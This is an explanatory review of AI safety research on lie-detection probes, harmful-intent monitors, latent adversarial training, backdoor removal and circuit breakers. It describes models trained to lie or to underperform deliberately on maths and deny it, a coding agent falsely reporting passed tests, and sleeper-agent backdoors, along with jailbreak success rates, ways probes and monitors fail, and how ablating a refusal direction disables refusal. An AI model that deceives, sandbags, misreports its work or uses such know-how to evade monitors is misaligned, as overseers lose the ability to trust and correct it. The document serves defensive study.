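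The follow-up probes use activations recorded after someone asks the model whether its last response was deceptive. The last two columns compare probes that use activations from this same point but were trained on different data. In every case, the activations contained information that separates lies from honest answers, but training on other lies did not yield the right direction.

An AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, and means the ordinary probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its sign would raise the score to 0.87 but lower the score on the first kind of lie to 0.16. To choose the right sign, an operator would have to know which kind of lie to expect, and a general probe is supposed to work without that information.

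More elaborate methods helped little. Probes that combined activations in more complex ways were not consistently better than logistic regression. On another model, Gemma 2 27B, a logistic probe averaged 0.50 across the four kinds with raw activations and 0.48 with features from a sparse autoencoder. Training on a mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not give the best result on any test. Using an earlier layer raised the score on wrong answers in a harmful context from 0.31 to 0.64, but lowered it on false claims about the model itself.

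Some of the labels may be wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports errors in the harm-pressure part of *Liars' Bench*, from which the last two kinds come. The paper also surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and finds limited evidence that those models believed anything different from what they said. For example, one model, trained to hide its knowledge that the user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of cases on new tasks.

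Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state a hidden fact in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One kind of model deliberately does badly on maths questions in English and denies doing so. The researchers tested two activation probes on these models. The first, from the research organisation Apollo Research, was trained on true facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The second, called Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.

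| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe scored barely above 0.5 on trained lies, but its AUROC was 0.75. It could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that 1% of ordinary answers would raise an alarm, no longer separated the two well. They also found a discrepancy in the threshold-setting code in the probe's original release. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

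The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. Did-You-Lie still reached 0.85 when the original model was given only instructions, and no extra training, to hide the user's gender. Its lower score after training is therefore probably an effect of the training. The Apollo probe was already near chance with instructions alone, so it had trouble with this type of lie whether the model was instructed or trained to tell it.

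Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, both probes were better at catching prompted lies in more capable models. Nobody has established the same trend for trained lies, which are closer to the case that worries safety researchers. The best detector of trained lies was another AI that read the models' reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden fact.

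### Deception or something that accompanies it

If training data always pair dishonesty with a particular kind of instruction, a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the dishonesty. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this using 15 personas that deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its usual assistant persona. This definition includes role-play the user requested, which is debatable, but the user receives the same false content either way.

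In the simpler test, each false answer follows a persona's instructions and each true answer follows the ordinary assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. In the harder test, the true and false answers both follow the persona's instructions, so only the answers differ.

A third test reverses the usual link between answering truthfully and following instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

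| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Simple facts, including forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

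The first two probes do well except when both answers follow the same instructions, where they do worse than chance. All four older probes in the table rate a wrong answer that follows instructions as more truthful than a correct answer that doesn't. The third probe fails this test but still works on personas. It was trained on pairs with identical instructions, so the instructions gave no information about the label.

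The researchers designed the last probe themselves. Its training data include questions where the instructions require the wrong answer, so neither obedience nor the likelihood of an answer indicates truth. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since they designed the data for that purpose. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data included no personas and the probe still scored at least 0.90 in both persona tests on all three models.

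The builder has to think of a misleading correlate before removing it in this way, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading correlates remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored only 0.17 on personas with the same instructions, so something those tests didn't cover must have caused the low score.

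Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that probes will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that responds to general misbehaviour could fulfil the weak hope by helping an auditor decide where to look, but it could not support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% probability", because the correlate it detects might be absent in the one case that matters.

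### Harmful prompts from new sources

Probes for harmful intent can also fail on prompts from new sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer's activations for one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful prompts from two other collections. Using a larger model did not prevent this. With one training set, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B recognised at most 0.5% of harmful prompts from either new collection.

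These figures use a fixed threshold, so part of the drop may come from placing it badly, as with the trained lies. But further experiments suggest that the probes also respond to a prompt's form. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts and kept their form, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers rephrased these versions, most of the false alarms disappeared.

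The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases, without access to the model, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets. High accuracy on those datasets is therefore little evidence that a probe has found harmful intent in the activations.

Each of these probes was trained on just two collections, so any consistent difference in style between the collections could serve as a shortcut. The results show that a probe trained on narrow data can fail badly, but they don't rule out that one trained on broader data would work well.

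### Probes in production

Google DeepMind used much broader data for the probes it has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a known harm, so the main question is whether the probes recognise it in unfamiliar forms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts labelled attacks and harmless questions that resemble them. The training data included short requests and conversations that gradually turned malicious, but no very long prompts or jailbreaks.

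The table shows the share of attacks missed by a plain linear probe, an improved probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to judge the prompt.

| Test attacks | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
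| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all tokens. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score 10 and the other 899,950 tokens each score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The improved probe scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, here 10. The windows come from earlier work by McKenzie and colleagues on detecting high-stakes conversations. The improved probe also passes the activations through a small neural network and learns which tokens to give more weight, so it isn't linear.

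Taking a maximum risks flagging long harmless prompts, because they have many chances to produce one high score. A version that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the improved probe flagged 1.2%. Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

The improved probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% where the probe was uncertain. They also cite 2025 and 2026 studies by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that probes can detect misuse and jailbreaks cheaply.

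The results on long prompts and known jailbreaks show that a probe can recognise a familiar harm in a new form, but the high miss rate on stories shows that it sometimes fails to. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, whose designers take the defence into account.

### Monitors for models they were never trained on

A linear probe works only on the model that supplied its training activations, so each new model usually needs new labelled examples. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that works on unfamiliar models without retraining. The monitor uses attention maps, which record how much each token draws on every earlier token. Each attention head in each layer produces one map.

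Attention heads at the same position in two models rarely do the same job. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but when Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared a signal of hallucination (made-up content) between heads at matching positions, the correlation was only 0.04. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their connecting weights leaves the model's output unchanged. LEMON is therefore built to give the same score whatever the order of the heads.

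Suppose the useful signal is 0.9 in one head and 0.1 in another. A probe that gives the heads weights of 2 and 1 scores 1.9, but only 1.1 if the next model has them in the opposite order. A monitor that treats the heads alike and adds their signals scores 1.0 in both cases. LEMON also treats heads alike, but uses a neural network that can learn more complex patterns than a sum. It handles shifts in the position of layers similarly, but only approximately.

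In the main tests, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. The table gives average AUROCs, using the better of LEMON's two versions for each task.

| Task | LEMON | Best other method | Ordinary probe from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Ordinary probes were no better than guessing when moved to a new model, while LEMON kept some predictive power. On ten additional models with new question datasets, LEMON averaged 0.68 at detecting hallucinations, compared with 0.54 for a method based on the model's confidence in each token. It adds less than 10% to generation time and can stop an answer partway through.

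An AUROC of 0.65 is closer to chance (0.5) than to reliable detection. The jailbreak test also used the same attack suffix on every request, in both training and testing, so LEMON was tested on a new model but not on a new attack. It also required labelled examples of the same misbehaviour from other models.

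## Training against worst-case changes to activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to give the right output while an optimiser perturbs its activations. Unlike monitors, which try to catch a model's failures, LAT changes the model's behaviour. The original, untargeted form needs no examples of harmful output. A later, targeted form needs them but works better against some jailbreaks.

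### Moving the attack inside the model

LAT is a variation on adversarial training, which alters a model's inputs. For a training image *x* with the correct label *y*, an optimiser looks for the small change *δ* to the pixels that most increases the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. The developer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Over many images, the objective is

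min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ), with ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the part of the network up to some layer, *g* is the rest, *θ* stands for all the weights, and *ε* limits the size of the change. The objective for LAT is

min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + *δ*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), with ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ *ε*

The only difference is the position of *δ*, which LAT adds to the activations *f*(*x*) and not to the input *x*.

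Suppose a layer has two activations, and the rest of the network multiplies them by 3 and 4 and adds the results. Activations of (1, 1) give a score of 7, and the model is right as long as the score is positive. The most damaging change of length 1 is (−0.6, −0.8), which points directly against the weights. It moves the activations to (0.4, 0.2) and lowers the score to 2. The worst change of length *ε* lowers the score by *ε* times the length of the weight vector, which is 5 here, so a change of length 1.4 would bring the score to zero.

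A random change does much less harm than the worst change of the same length. In a layer with 4,096 activations, it typically shifts such a score by about a 64th as much. Casper and colleagues therefore used random changes as a control, to test whether searching for the worst change matters.

No simple formula gives the worst change in a deep network, so the optimiser takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss. If the change grows longer than *ε*, the optimiser shrinks it back to that length. This finds a damaging change, but not necessarily the most damaging one.

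A given *ε* is also hard to interpret. If training doubled the activations in the example to (2, 2), the score would be 14, and a change of length 1 could lower it only to 9. So a model could meet the objective partly by making its activations larger. The same *ε* can also be a large change in one layer and a small one in another. When Casper and colleagues compared layers, they set *ε* to a fixed proportion of the activations' length, but they found no principled way to choose its size.

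An optimiser can't change a word by a small amount, so adversarial training for language models often alters the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. LAT alters activations in deeper layers, where the model has begun to combine tokens into more abstract features.

### One internal change for many unknown inputs

Vision researchers were perturbing hidden layers by 2018, mainly as a way to make models resist small changes to pixels with little compute. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger made the safety argument, which concerns failures that testers cannot trigger. Hubinger set it out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

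Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of a deceptive model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored at the time. The model can easily check for the factors, but testers can't write such an input without factoring the number. Somebody might still publish the factors after the model's release.

To make the testers' job easier, Christiano proposed that they only describe an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors". The developer would then judge how the model would behave if it received one. The descriptions need limits, since no model could pass a test on "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely the model is to receive a matching input in use.

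LAT replaces the description with a change to the activations. If part of the network records whether the factors are present, the optimiser can search for a change that switches that part on directly. In the two-activation example, if the model's score stays positive under every change of length 1, it also stays positive for every input whose activations lie within distance 1 of (1, 1). This holds whether the input contains a strange word, a particular date or something nobody has thought of.

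This protection covers only changes up to the chosen distance. An unknown trigger that moved the activations by 3 could lower the score from 7 to −8. The optimiser can also fail to set off a bad mechanism that depends on many activations at once. If the mechanism takes effect only when 100 activations each move by 1, the whole change has a length of 10, so training with an *ε* of 5 would never set it off.

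*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic that supports the hope behind LAT. Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but unsafe behaviour increased when researchers altered its activations to make it less aware of being tested. In one trial, the misalignment rate was 8%.

However, the same paper's main result is a reason for caution. It concerns steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations at every token. Activations vary continuously, but a model can receive only finitely many prompts within its length limit, so prompts produce only isolated points in activation space. Mishra and colleagues prove, under assumptions that fit ordinary training, that steered activations have zero probability of exactly matching those of any prompt. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activations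 at one token almost surely fails to match them at the next.

The theorem covers steering but not LAT, whose changes differ from one training example to another. An exact match is also stricter than safety requires, because a prompt whose activations came very close to the altered ones would probably have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues tested prompts on three models and found none that came close, but they couldn't try every prompt.

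Much of LAT's training may therefore involve states that will never occur. Casper and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping each altered activation within the range of values seen in the current batch of training examples. But a combination of activations can be impossible even if each value is normal. They also tried allowing larger changes to activations that normally vary more, much as a limit on Mahalanobis distance would, and found no clear difference in the results.

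### Results on images and text

In 2024, Casper and colleagues ran the first broad test of LAT against failures left out of training. They planted trojans in each model by training it on altered data, then trained it further on clean data with no triggers, using random changes, adversarial training or LAT.

Each method trades some ordinary accuracy for robustness, so a fair comparison needed more than a single run. They varied *ε*, saved the model at several points in each run, and plotted ordinary performance against robustness. The best points form a trade-off curve, and a larger area under it means better combinations of the two. The table shows how much more LAT increased this area than adversarial training did.

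| Task | Test | LAT's extra improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 18 withheld kinds of attack | 68% |
| Image classification | Trojans triggered by a patch | 68% |
| Image classification | Trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% |
| Text classification | Attacks written by people | 1.1% |
| Text classification | Trojans | 1.0% |

These figures are relative to adversarial training. If adversarial training had expanded the area by 10 units, LAT would have expanded it by 16.8 units in the first row and 10.15 in the third. The figures don't show how many attacks still succeeded.

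The image model was a standard network trained on ImageNet. Four of its trojans responded to a small square patch placed on the image, and the other four to something already in some photographs. LAT produced every point on the image trade-off curves, so its advantage did not depend on a single setting. It helped far less with natural triggers than with patches. This is a poor sign for unforeseen failures, which are more likely to begin with something that occurs naturally.

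In most of the adversarial training runs on image models, most of the saved models were less robust to the withheld attacks than before the training. Training against small changes to pixels had apparently made them more vulnerable to other changes.

In the text classification task, the model had to recognise descriptions of people being injured. LAT did best where ordinary performance and robustness were both fairly good, but not along the whole trade-off curve between them. The trojans were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. Removing these trojans shows that the model forgot specific sentences, which is easier than forgetting a general rule.

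For text generation, Casper and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and two collections of good and bad responses, one from Anthropic and one called BeaverTails. The trojans were the same for both, keywords that led to nonsense sentences. LAT removed them better than adversarial training on the Anthropic collection, but worse on BeaverTails. LAT was better at making the model forget harmful text from BeaverTails. The good and bad responses in the Anthropic collection were too similar to compare how well the methods made the model forget.

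### Entrenched trojans and the choice of layer

Under some settings, LAT, adversarial training and training with random changes each strengthened the trojans in Llama, making the model more likely to produce the nonsense sentence after the keyword. An earlier study of the sleeper agents, the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, also found that adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor.

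This is a serious problem for a method meant to work on unknown failures. Casper and colleagues could tell which runs were harmful because they knew the trigger keywords. An operator who doesn't know them sees only ordinary performance, which may be just as good after a harmful run as after a helpful one.

LAT also depends heavily on which layer's activations the optimiser changes. The best results came from layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier, and the generation experiments used layer 4 of 32. In the image network, the optimiser changed activations after all the main processing blocks, so a rule for choosing the layer in one kind of network doesn't carry over to another. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and harder to set up well.

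Choosing which layer to perturb can rely on advance knowledge of the failures being tested. For text classification, the published comparison of layers measured robustness on the same human-written attacks as the main test. LAT's advantage on that test was only about 1%, so it might have disappeared if the layer had been chosen without those attacks. The advantage was larger on images, so layer choice is less likely to explain all of it, but those results come from a different kind of model.

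### Naming the harmful behaviour

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the optimiser a specific goal. Untargeted LAT pushes the model away from the right answer *y*. Targeted LAT pushes it towards a chosen bad answer *ỹ*:

min_δᵢ L(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + *δ*ᵢ), *ỹ*ᵢ), with ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ *ε*

The model then learns to give the right answer while this change is in place.

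The optimiser's goal matters because a model can be wrong in many ways, and an untargeted optimiser finds the easiest one. Suppose a model is about to refuse a dangerous request, and a change of the permitted size can raise the score of nonsense by 6 points relative to the refusal, or the score of a harmful answer by 5. An untargeted optimiser may push the model towards nonsense, which gives the model little practice at resisting the change that matters. A targeted optimiser always pushes it towards the harmful answer.

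In exchange, the builder has to supply the harmful answers. For their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model invent harmful requests, a second answer them and a third refuse them. They did not have to supply any jailbreaks, so targeted LAT is still threat-agnostic in the weaker sense.

They changed the activations at four layers spread through the network, which usually worked better than changing one and made the choice of layer matter less. They still tuned the size of the change, and the dataset and layers affected the results. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The last column is for refusal training combined with adversarial changes to both the embeddings and the deeper activations.

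| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request rewritten by another AI | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Answer with a supplied opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

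The gains extend to several attack families absent from training, but the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from LAT itself. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested a version that changed only the embeddings, which cut every attack success rate to 4.3% or less. That left little for the deeper changes to improve, although adding them gave the best average.

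The absolute figures depend on which grader scores the answers. Those above come from an automatic grader called StrongREJECT. When Sheshadri and colleagues used the HarmBench grader instead, the success rate of rewritten requests against the original Llama-3-8B rose from 8.9% to 54%, though the ranking of the methods stayed similar.

LAT needed about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2, a defence that repeatedly searches for adversarial text during training. Working inside the model takes less compute because the optimiser can make small continuous changes instead of trying one word after another.

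Untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted version, or slightly worse, against most of these attacks, but much worse against supplied openings and GCG suffixes. It harmed general performance less. In this comparison, the untargeted optimiser searched only for activation changes that prevented a refusal, not for ones that produced a harmful answer. It still started from harmful requests paired with refusals, so it required more advance knowledge than the 2024 experiments by Casper and colleagues, which used ordinary tasks.

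### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five models that answer harmful requests when a keyword is present. They trained the models, with and without LAT, to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones taken from a separate dataset. They didn't use the keyword or the models' own bad answers in this training.

Another model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. For one backdoor, answers to triggered prompts scored −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with LAT. The LAT-trained model scored 4.3 without the trigger, so the backdoor still had some effect. For another backdoor, the score on triggered prompts rose from −4.6 to 0.0 with LAT, compared with 3.9 without the trigger. LAT helped in all five cases, while ordinary preference training made one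 backdoor worse.

The results support a narrower claim than the suggestion that LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem, because the training discouraged the same behaviour that the keywords triggered. A developer who trained against harmful answers to requests would have no particular reason to expect the training to remove a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. They would need to train against examples of such code, so they would already have to suspect that it was the problem.

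It is also unclear whether LAT removes a harmful ability or only suppresses it. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but retraining still restored an average of 59.9% of the lost performance, compared with 74.7% after methods without LAT.

### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

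In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with adversarial training on its embeddings, and one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer. Earlier research had found that refusal in a model depends mainly on a single direction in its activations. Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, which would make it harder to disable.

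They recorded the difference in activations between 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones, then used singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in data and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. The first two directions accounted for 54% and about 20% after LAT, compared with 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% after adversarial training. LAT had concentrated the difference in two directions instead of dispersing it.

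To test the consequences, they removed the refusal direction from each model's activations and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They also tried removing refusal directions taken from the other models.

| Model | Own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| With adversarial training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
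| With LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The LAT model resisted the original model's direction better than the original did, but the LAT model's own direction was the most effective against all three models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT may protect against known attacks while leaving a model more exposed to an attack tailored to it. It is uncertain whether the LAT model is more exposed than the original, since the 95% confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap and the gap could be due to chance. The advantage of adversarial training is clear.

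An attacker needs access to a model's activations to do this, so the weakness matters mainly for models whose weights are public. The study covers one small model. It shows that training against worst-case internal changes doesn't necessarily protect against a particular internal change made later, although Casper and colleagues never claimed that it would. They used internal changes only as a means to make models robust to unforeseen inputs.

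### Jailbreak tests in 2026

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied seven kinds of jailbreak to three open models and found shortcomings in targeted LAT. They argue that it trains against too narrow a range of behaviour, because the builder supplies one fixed harmful answer to each request. Real jailbreaks may make a model answer in code, in another language or in the role of a character.

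Their alternative, target-free LAT, learns many internal changes at once. It adds each change at an early layer and measures the shift it causes at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. It then chooses the changes to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. The nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, is large when the shifts are strong and point in different directions.

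For example, two shifts of length 1 in the same direction, (1, 0) and (1, 0), give a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41. Two shifts at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give 2. Maximising the norm therefore favours finding a second way to change the model's behaviour over repeating the first. Averaging over requests also favours changes that have the same effect on all of them, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

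The table shows each model's StrongREJECT scores, which measure harmful compliance (lower is better), and the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests it refused. The middle column is the average score across six of the seven attacks. The seventh, which disguises requests as code, has its own column.

| Model | Six attacks, average score | Code-based attack, score | Harmless requests refused |
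|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 30.5 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted LAT | 8.6 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, target-free LAT | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 14.6 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, target-free LAT | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 55.0 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B, targeted LAT | 11.1 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
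| Mistral-7B, target-free LAT | 4.7 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted LAT cut the average score by more than two thirds on every model but barely affected the code-based attack, so the worst internal change towards one kind of harmful answer does not represent every input that leads to harm. Targeted LAT also made Llama refuse nearly four in ten of the harmless requests.

The diversity of the changes seems to explain much of the improvement. Chen and colleagues found that some of the changes from target-free LAT led to answers in code, others to answers in other languages or to role-play. In a separate test on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as using all 512. The lower rate of unnecessary refusals is less conclusive, because the training data included 1,000 harmless requests from the same collection as the test, though not the same requests.

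The name "target-free" is somewhat misleading, because the method still requires some prior knowledge of the failure. The builder no longer needs sample harmful answers, but still needs 1,000 harmful requests and has to know that the model should refuse them. The method could not be applied in this form to a failure that doesn't begin with a harmful request, such as an agent that starts cheating on an ordinary task.

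The choice of training requests may also limit this kind of training. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to simple rewordings and translations of harmful requests. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of what people might write. An optimiser can search thoroughly around each training example without coming near a request phrased in an unfamiliar way.

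Their remedy uses a second language model to generate varied, realistic requests for adversarial training. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it lowered Qwen's average score on the six attacks to 6.9, compared with 8.6 for targeted LAT, but Qwen still scored 19.4 on the code-based attack. In the same tests, targeted LAT more than halved the score for multilingual attacks on all three models, so some protection does carry over between languages.

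*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) proposes a rival way to remove unknown backdoors. The defender plants backdoors with known triggers, so that the unknown backdoor groups together with them and the defender can remove both. Averaged across triggers that were a word, a sentence or a paragraph long, the attack success rate afterwards was 5.9% on Mistral-7B, 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. A defender can therefore sometimes remove a backdoor without searching for the worst-case change to activations. Which method is better remains unclear, because these figures aren't comparable with the safety scores that Sheshadri and colleagues reported.

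## Redirecting the activations behind harmful output

Circuit breakers change the activations that lead to harmful output, so that a model that begins a harmful answer switches to nonsense or a refusal. The training method, called representation rerouting, specifies what those activations should become, which LAT does not. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a language model writes an answer one token at a time and an attacker has to keep control at every step, so a defence has many chances to interrupt.

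### Two datasets and two losses

The method requires two collections of text. One, the circuit breaker set, contains harmful requests with harmful answers. Zou and colleagues had a language model without safeguards write the requests and answers, then deleted samples worded too much like a request in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing.

Llama-3-8B needed extra training examples because it usually refuses harmful requests, and a refusal doesn't produce the activations that training is meant to change. The researchers therefore added harmful answers with the requests removed. This lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

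The model should not change on the retain set, which included ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. For Llama, the retain set also included refusals. Leaving the refusals out reduced attack success further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model under training. If *h* stands for the frozen copy's activations at some layer and *h*′ for the new model's, the two losses are

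rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), on the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖*h* − *h*′‖, on the retain set

The cosine similarity cos(*h*, *h*′) is *h* · *h*′ divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 if the activations point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change with each step *t* of the *T* training steps:

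*c*_rerouting = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*), *c*_retain = *αt*/2*T*

For Llama, *α* was 10 and *T* was 150. Over training, the weight on disrupting harmful activations therefore fell linearly from 10 to 5, while the weight on keeping harmless ones intact rose from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained only a small set of added weights, which took 20 minutes on one AI chip.

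Suppose a layer has two activations, and a harmful answer gives (3, 4) in the original model. The new model starts with the same values, so the cosine between the two is 1. If training moves the new model's activations to (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6, and at (4, −3) it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. At (−3, −4) the cosine is −1, but the cut-off keeps the loss at zero, so the loss doesn't push the activations past a right angle. Doubling the activations to (6, 8) would leave the cosine at 1, so changing their length alone can't reduce the loss.

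Suppose the harmful activations have reached (5, 0), and a harmless answer's activations have drifted from (2, −1) to (2, 0), which gives a retain loss of 1. With the halfway weights, the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 1 = 7, of which 4.5 comes from the harmful answer. With the final weights, the total is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 = 8, of which 5 comes from the harmless answer.

The later layers learned to continue a harmful answer from activations like (3, 4), and they can make little use of (4, −3). With 4,096 activations there are 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to the original one, and the loss doesn't favour any of them. Zou and colleagues also tried sending the activations towards random directions, but training was less stable.

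Under attack, the trained model often starts writing harmful text, then switches to meaningless words before revealing anything useful. In other cases, the activations change earlier, while the model is still processing the prompt. Their norms often grow much larger as well, although neither loss requires this. A probe could therefore detect that the circuit breaker has acted, and the operator could replace the nonsense with a proper message.

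### What "attack-agnostic" covers

The method is attack-agnostic in the sense that its training set contains no jailbreaks. But its settings were chosen using known attacks from HarmBench, which was also the benchmark for the main tests.

The builder also has to supply examples of harmful outputs, and the subjects they cover affect which attacks the model resists. Zou and colleagues split their data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama model on each and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks best in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. A builder can therefore leave out individual requests, but leaving out a whole category of harm is risky.

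The output must also be recognisable as harmful. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not stop an attack that makes a model mislabel an image, because no label is harmful in itself. The same problem arises with a coding agent that reports "all tests passed" when they did not. An honest agent whose tests had passed would write the same words, so rerouting could help only if the activations behind the false report differed from those behind a true one. Zou and colleagues suggest that a different circuit breaker set might reduce dishonesty or power-seeking, but did not test this.

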